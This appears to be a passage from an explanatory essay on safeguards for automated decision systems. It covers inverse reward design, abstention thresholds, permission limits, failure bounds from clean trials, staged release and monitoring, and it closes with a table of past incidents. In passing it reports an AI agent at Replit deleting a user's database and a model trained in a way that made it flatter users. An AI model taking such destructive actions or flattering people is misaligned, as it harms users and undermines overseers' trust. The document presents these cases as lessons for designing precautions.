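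All five answers from OpenAI's models were flagged for 9.7 per cent of the requests on which the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those on which they disagreed least. However, the judges were unreliable. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. One judge flagged 48 per cent of the answers, and the other two flagged about 36 per cent. After reading examples, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the judges' disagreement to ambiguous rules. Some of it may be poor judging, and five models from one company can also share a training fault unrelated to the text of the rules.

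These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers built every request around a conflict. The method is most useful as a low-effort way to find passages that people should reread. It is much less likely to find a bad rule that is clearly written. The Dutch "all or nothing" rule, for example, would have produced hardly any disagreement, because everyone could see what it required.

### Treating the objective as evidence

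A designer who writes a numerical objective for a robot usually has a particular environment in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot should treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in that environment, not as a definitive statement of what she wants in every environment.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her objective contains no penalty for it. Her objective is a list of weights, *w̃*, one for each feature of the robot's path. The robot considers other lists, *w*, that might be what she really wanted, and gives each a probability:

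*P*(*w* | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *M* is the environment Alice had in mind, and *φ̃* is the average amount of each feature in the robot's behaviour when it follows her objective there. The product *w*·*φ̃* is therefore that behaviour's score under the candidate *w*. A larger *β* means that Alice is assumed to be better at writing objectives. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every objective she could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more likely just by scoring all behaviour highly. A candidate is likely if it was plausible to begin with and if Alice's objective leads to behaviour in *M* that scores well under that candidate, compared with the behaviour her other possible objectives would produce.

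Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps, one of them across lava, and a long route takes eight. Taken literally, Alice's objective gives 6 points for the short route and 2 for the long one. Suppose also that the robot considers three equally plausible values for a step on lava: −10, 0 and +10. Alice's environment contained no lava, so no objective she could have written there would have led the robot onto it. The formula therefore leaves all three values equally likely, and the robot learns nothing about lava from her omission.

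The robot must also use this uncertainty cautiously. The short route is worth −4, 6 or 16 points, an average of 6, while the long route is worth 2 points whatever lava is worth. A robot that maximises the average therefore takes the short route and walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one.

They tested this in small simulated worlds. The design environment contained only dirt, grass and targets, while the test environment also had 5 per cent lava. The robots that used the method entered lava less often than those that took the objective literally. This held even when the designer had not labelled lava and the robot had only raw measurements of the ground. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into the three known types, because it could mistake lava for a target.

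The same caution makes a robot avoid good surprises, so it would also walk around the unfamiliar square if it held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer to be the key to improving the method, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the system ask her to choose between possible objectives. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had designers write a separate objective for each of several environments, then inferred one that fitted them all. Neither paper shows how to apply the formula to something as complicated as a chatbot, where it is far harder to compute what each possible objective would lead to than in a grid of squares.

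The method also assumes that the stated objective worked well where the designer tried it. This was false for the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, so a system that trusted the designers' choice would have learned the wrong objective. A better precaution for a proxy like that is to compare its rankings with a second measure before release. Obermeyer and colleagues made such a comparison after the algorithm was already in use.

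### Checking inputs and declining to decide

The easiest things to check about a record are who made it, when, and what period it covers. The pension program could accept a death entry only from a file with the register office's digital signature, which would stop most forgeries, and could reject last week's copy. A check on the period covered would have alerted HMRC that its travel data went back five years instead of one. But a false record can still pass all these checks, as Mrs Hale's would have after the clerk picked her from the list by mistake.

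A system can also abstain, which means that it makes no decision and passes the case on. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should do this in the 1950s. Let *p* be the probability that a pensioner is dead, *h* the cost of stopping a living person's pension, *c* the cost of paying a dead one and *r* the cost of an enquiry that settles the matter. Stopping the pension has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*h* and paying it has an expected cost of *pc*. The enquiry is cheaper than either when

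*r*/*c* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*h*.

A program may have to decide whether to keep paying a pension to someone who might have died. If wrongly stopping the pension costs £5,000, wrongly paying it costs £500 and abstaining costs £20, the program should pay when the probability of death is below 4 per cent, stop the pension when the probability is above 99.6 per cent, and otherwise abstain.

Some evidence suggests that permission to abstain changes what a system does. When Anthropic told a model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so. But the rule above depends on trustworthy probabilities, which a system often lacks in unfamiliar cases. The enquiry also has to settle the matter, which a hurried official with the same false record will not do. Most importantly, some default has to apply while the case waits. HMRC's staff opened enquiries when they were unsure, but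 they suspended child benefit in the meantime, so families went without the money while their cases were unresolved.

Before taking an action that is hard to undo, the agency can look for independent confirmation. Suppose 100,000 pensioners die each year and the register falsely lists another 100 as dead. If the agency writes to everyone listed and keeps paying for four weeks, 90 of the 100 living people might reply and keep their pensions. But at £200 a week, it would also pay £80 million to people who had died and have to recover it from their estates. It would do better to check a second record first, such as a hospital's. If that confirms 95 per cent of the real deaths within a day, only the other 5,000 and the false entries need a letter, and the overpayment falls to about £4 million. This works only if the hospital did not copy the death from the register.

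### Limiting what a wrong decision can do

Some errors will get past all these checks, so designers should also restrict what the system can do. The pension program could be allowed to pause payments but not to close a file or take money back. A coding agent can work on a copy of a database, with a password that does not allow it to delete the original. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model misreads its instructions. Some defenses against prompt injection rely on the same principle.

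Permissions do not prevent harm from actions the system needs for its work, as in the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Tight permissions also interfere with that work, and a user who has to approve every step may eventually grant the system every permission.

Reversible steps give people time to notice a mistake. Pausing a pension is better than closing the file, because an official can lift the pause in a minute and pay the arrears. But designers should judge whether a step is reversible by its effect on the person. Paying a pension three weeks late settles the agency's accounts, but the pensioner may already have lost their flat.

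### What clean trials can show

Before release, a company will usually test the whole system and count failures. Suppose there are none in *n* independent trials. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, a clean record has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

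The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate, with 5,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.05 |

A fleet of cars that passes 1,000 trials of a situation without a failure could still fail 15 times a week if it meets that situation 5,000 times a week. The true number may well be zero, but a fleet with that failure rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing every trial, so the test cannot rule it out with more than 95 per cent confidence. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.47 per cent, or 24 failures a week.

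Even these figures are too favourable if the trials are alike. Uber's 50,000 trips along the route in Tempe did not each test how a car would respond to a person pushing a bicycle across the road. The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled, and an attacker will choose others. After a software change, the old trials count only for behaviour that the change does not affect. The Waymo recall followed an update that changed how the cars applied an existing rule.

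### Releasing in stages and watching the results

Because tests leave this much uncertainty, companies often release a system to a few users first. If one car in a hundred receives new software, the new version handles 50 of the fleet's 5,000 weekly encounters. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, it would fail about once every seven weeks, instead of 15 times a week across the whole fleet. But the company also learns slowly, since it needs 20 weeks to observe another 1,000 encounters. It may also miss seasonal problems, since a trial in July would provide almost no data on school buses.

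The 2022 edition of ISO's standard added a chapter on monitoring after release. Monitoring works best when it uses a different measure from the one the system optimises. OpenAI tested its flattering model partly by users' approval, which the training had also rewarded. A benefit agency could count successful appeals and compare them between groups of claimants. Because many people who wrongly lose money never appeal, it could also contact a random sample of those whose payments it has stopped.

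Someone also has to act on the results. Tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's averaging, which was a clear warning, but the government kept using the method. An agency can make such warnings harder to ignore by deciding before release that, for example, it will suspend the program if more than five in a hundred sampled decisions are wrong. It can also give the power to suspend the program to someone whose budget does not depend on the savings.

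### Six earlier cases

The matches in this table are judgements made with hindsight. Only the Boeing 737 MAX match has firmer support, because regulators later required that precaution.

| Case | Precaution most likely to have stopped it (judgement) | Why it would probably have worked | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's crash in Tempe | STPA | Analysts would have had to consider a car that does not brake while someone crosses mid-block | Uber knew that people crossed there and might still have relied on the operator |
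| Hospital algorithm that predicted cost | Comparison with a second measure before release | Differences in illness at equal scores were visible in existing health records | A hospital interested mainly in savings might not have looked |
| Robodebt | Independent confirmation before billing | Payslips or bank statements show what a person earned in each fortnight | Officials had already disregarded legal advice |
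| Boeing 737 MAX | Independent confirmation by a second sensor | The two readings differed widely on both fatal flights | One cause, such as ice, can affect both sensors |
| Gun alert in Baltimore County | Freshness check before anyone calls the police | Reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it | The principal could have reported it without using the software |
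| Database deleted by Replit's agent | Limited permissions | An agent without the right to delete the database cannot do so | The user might have granted that right to save time |
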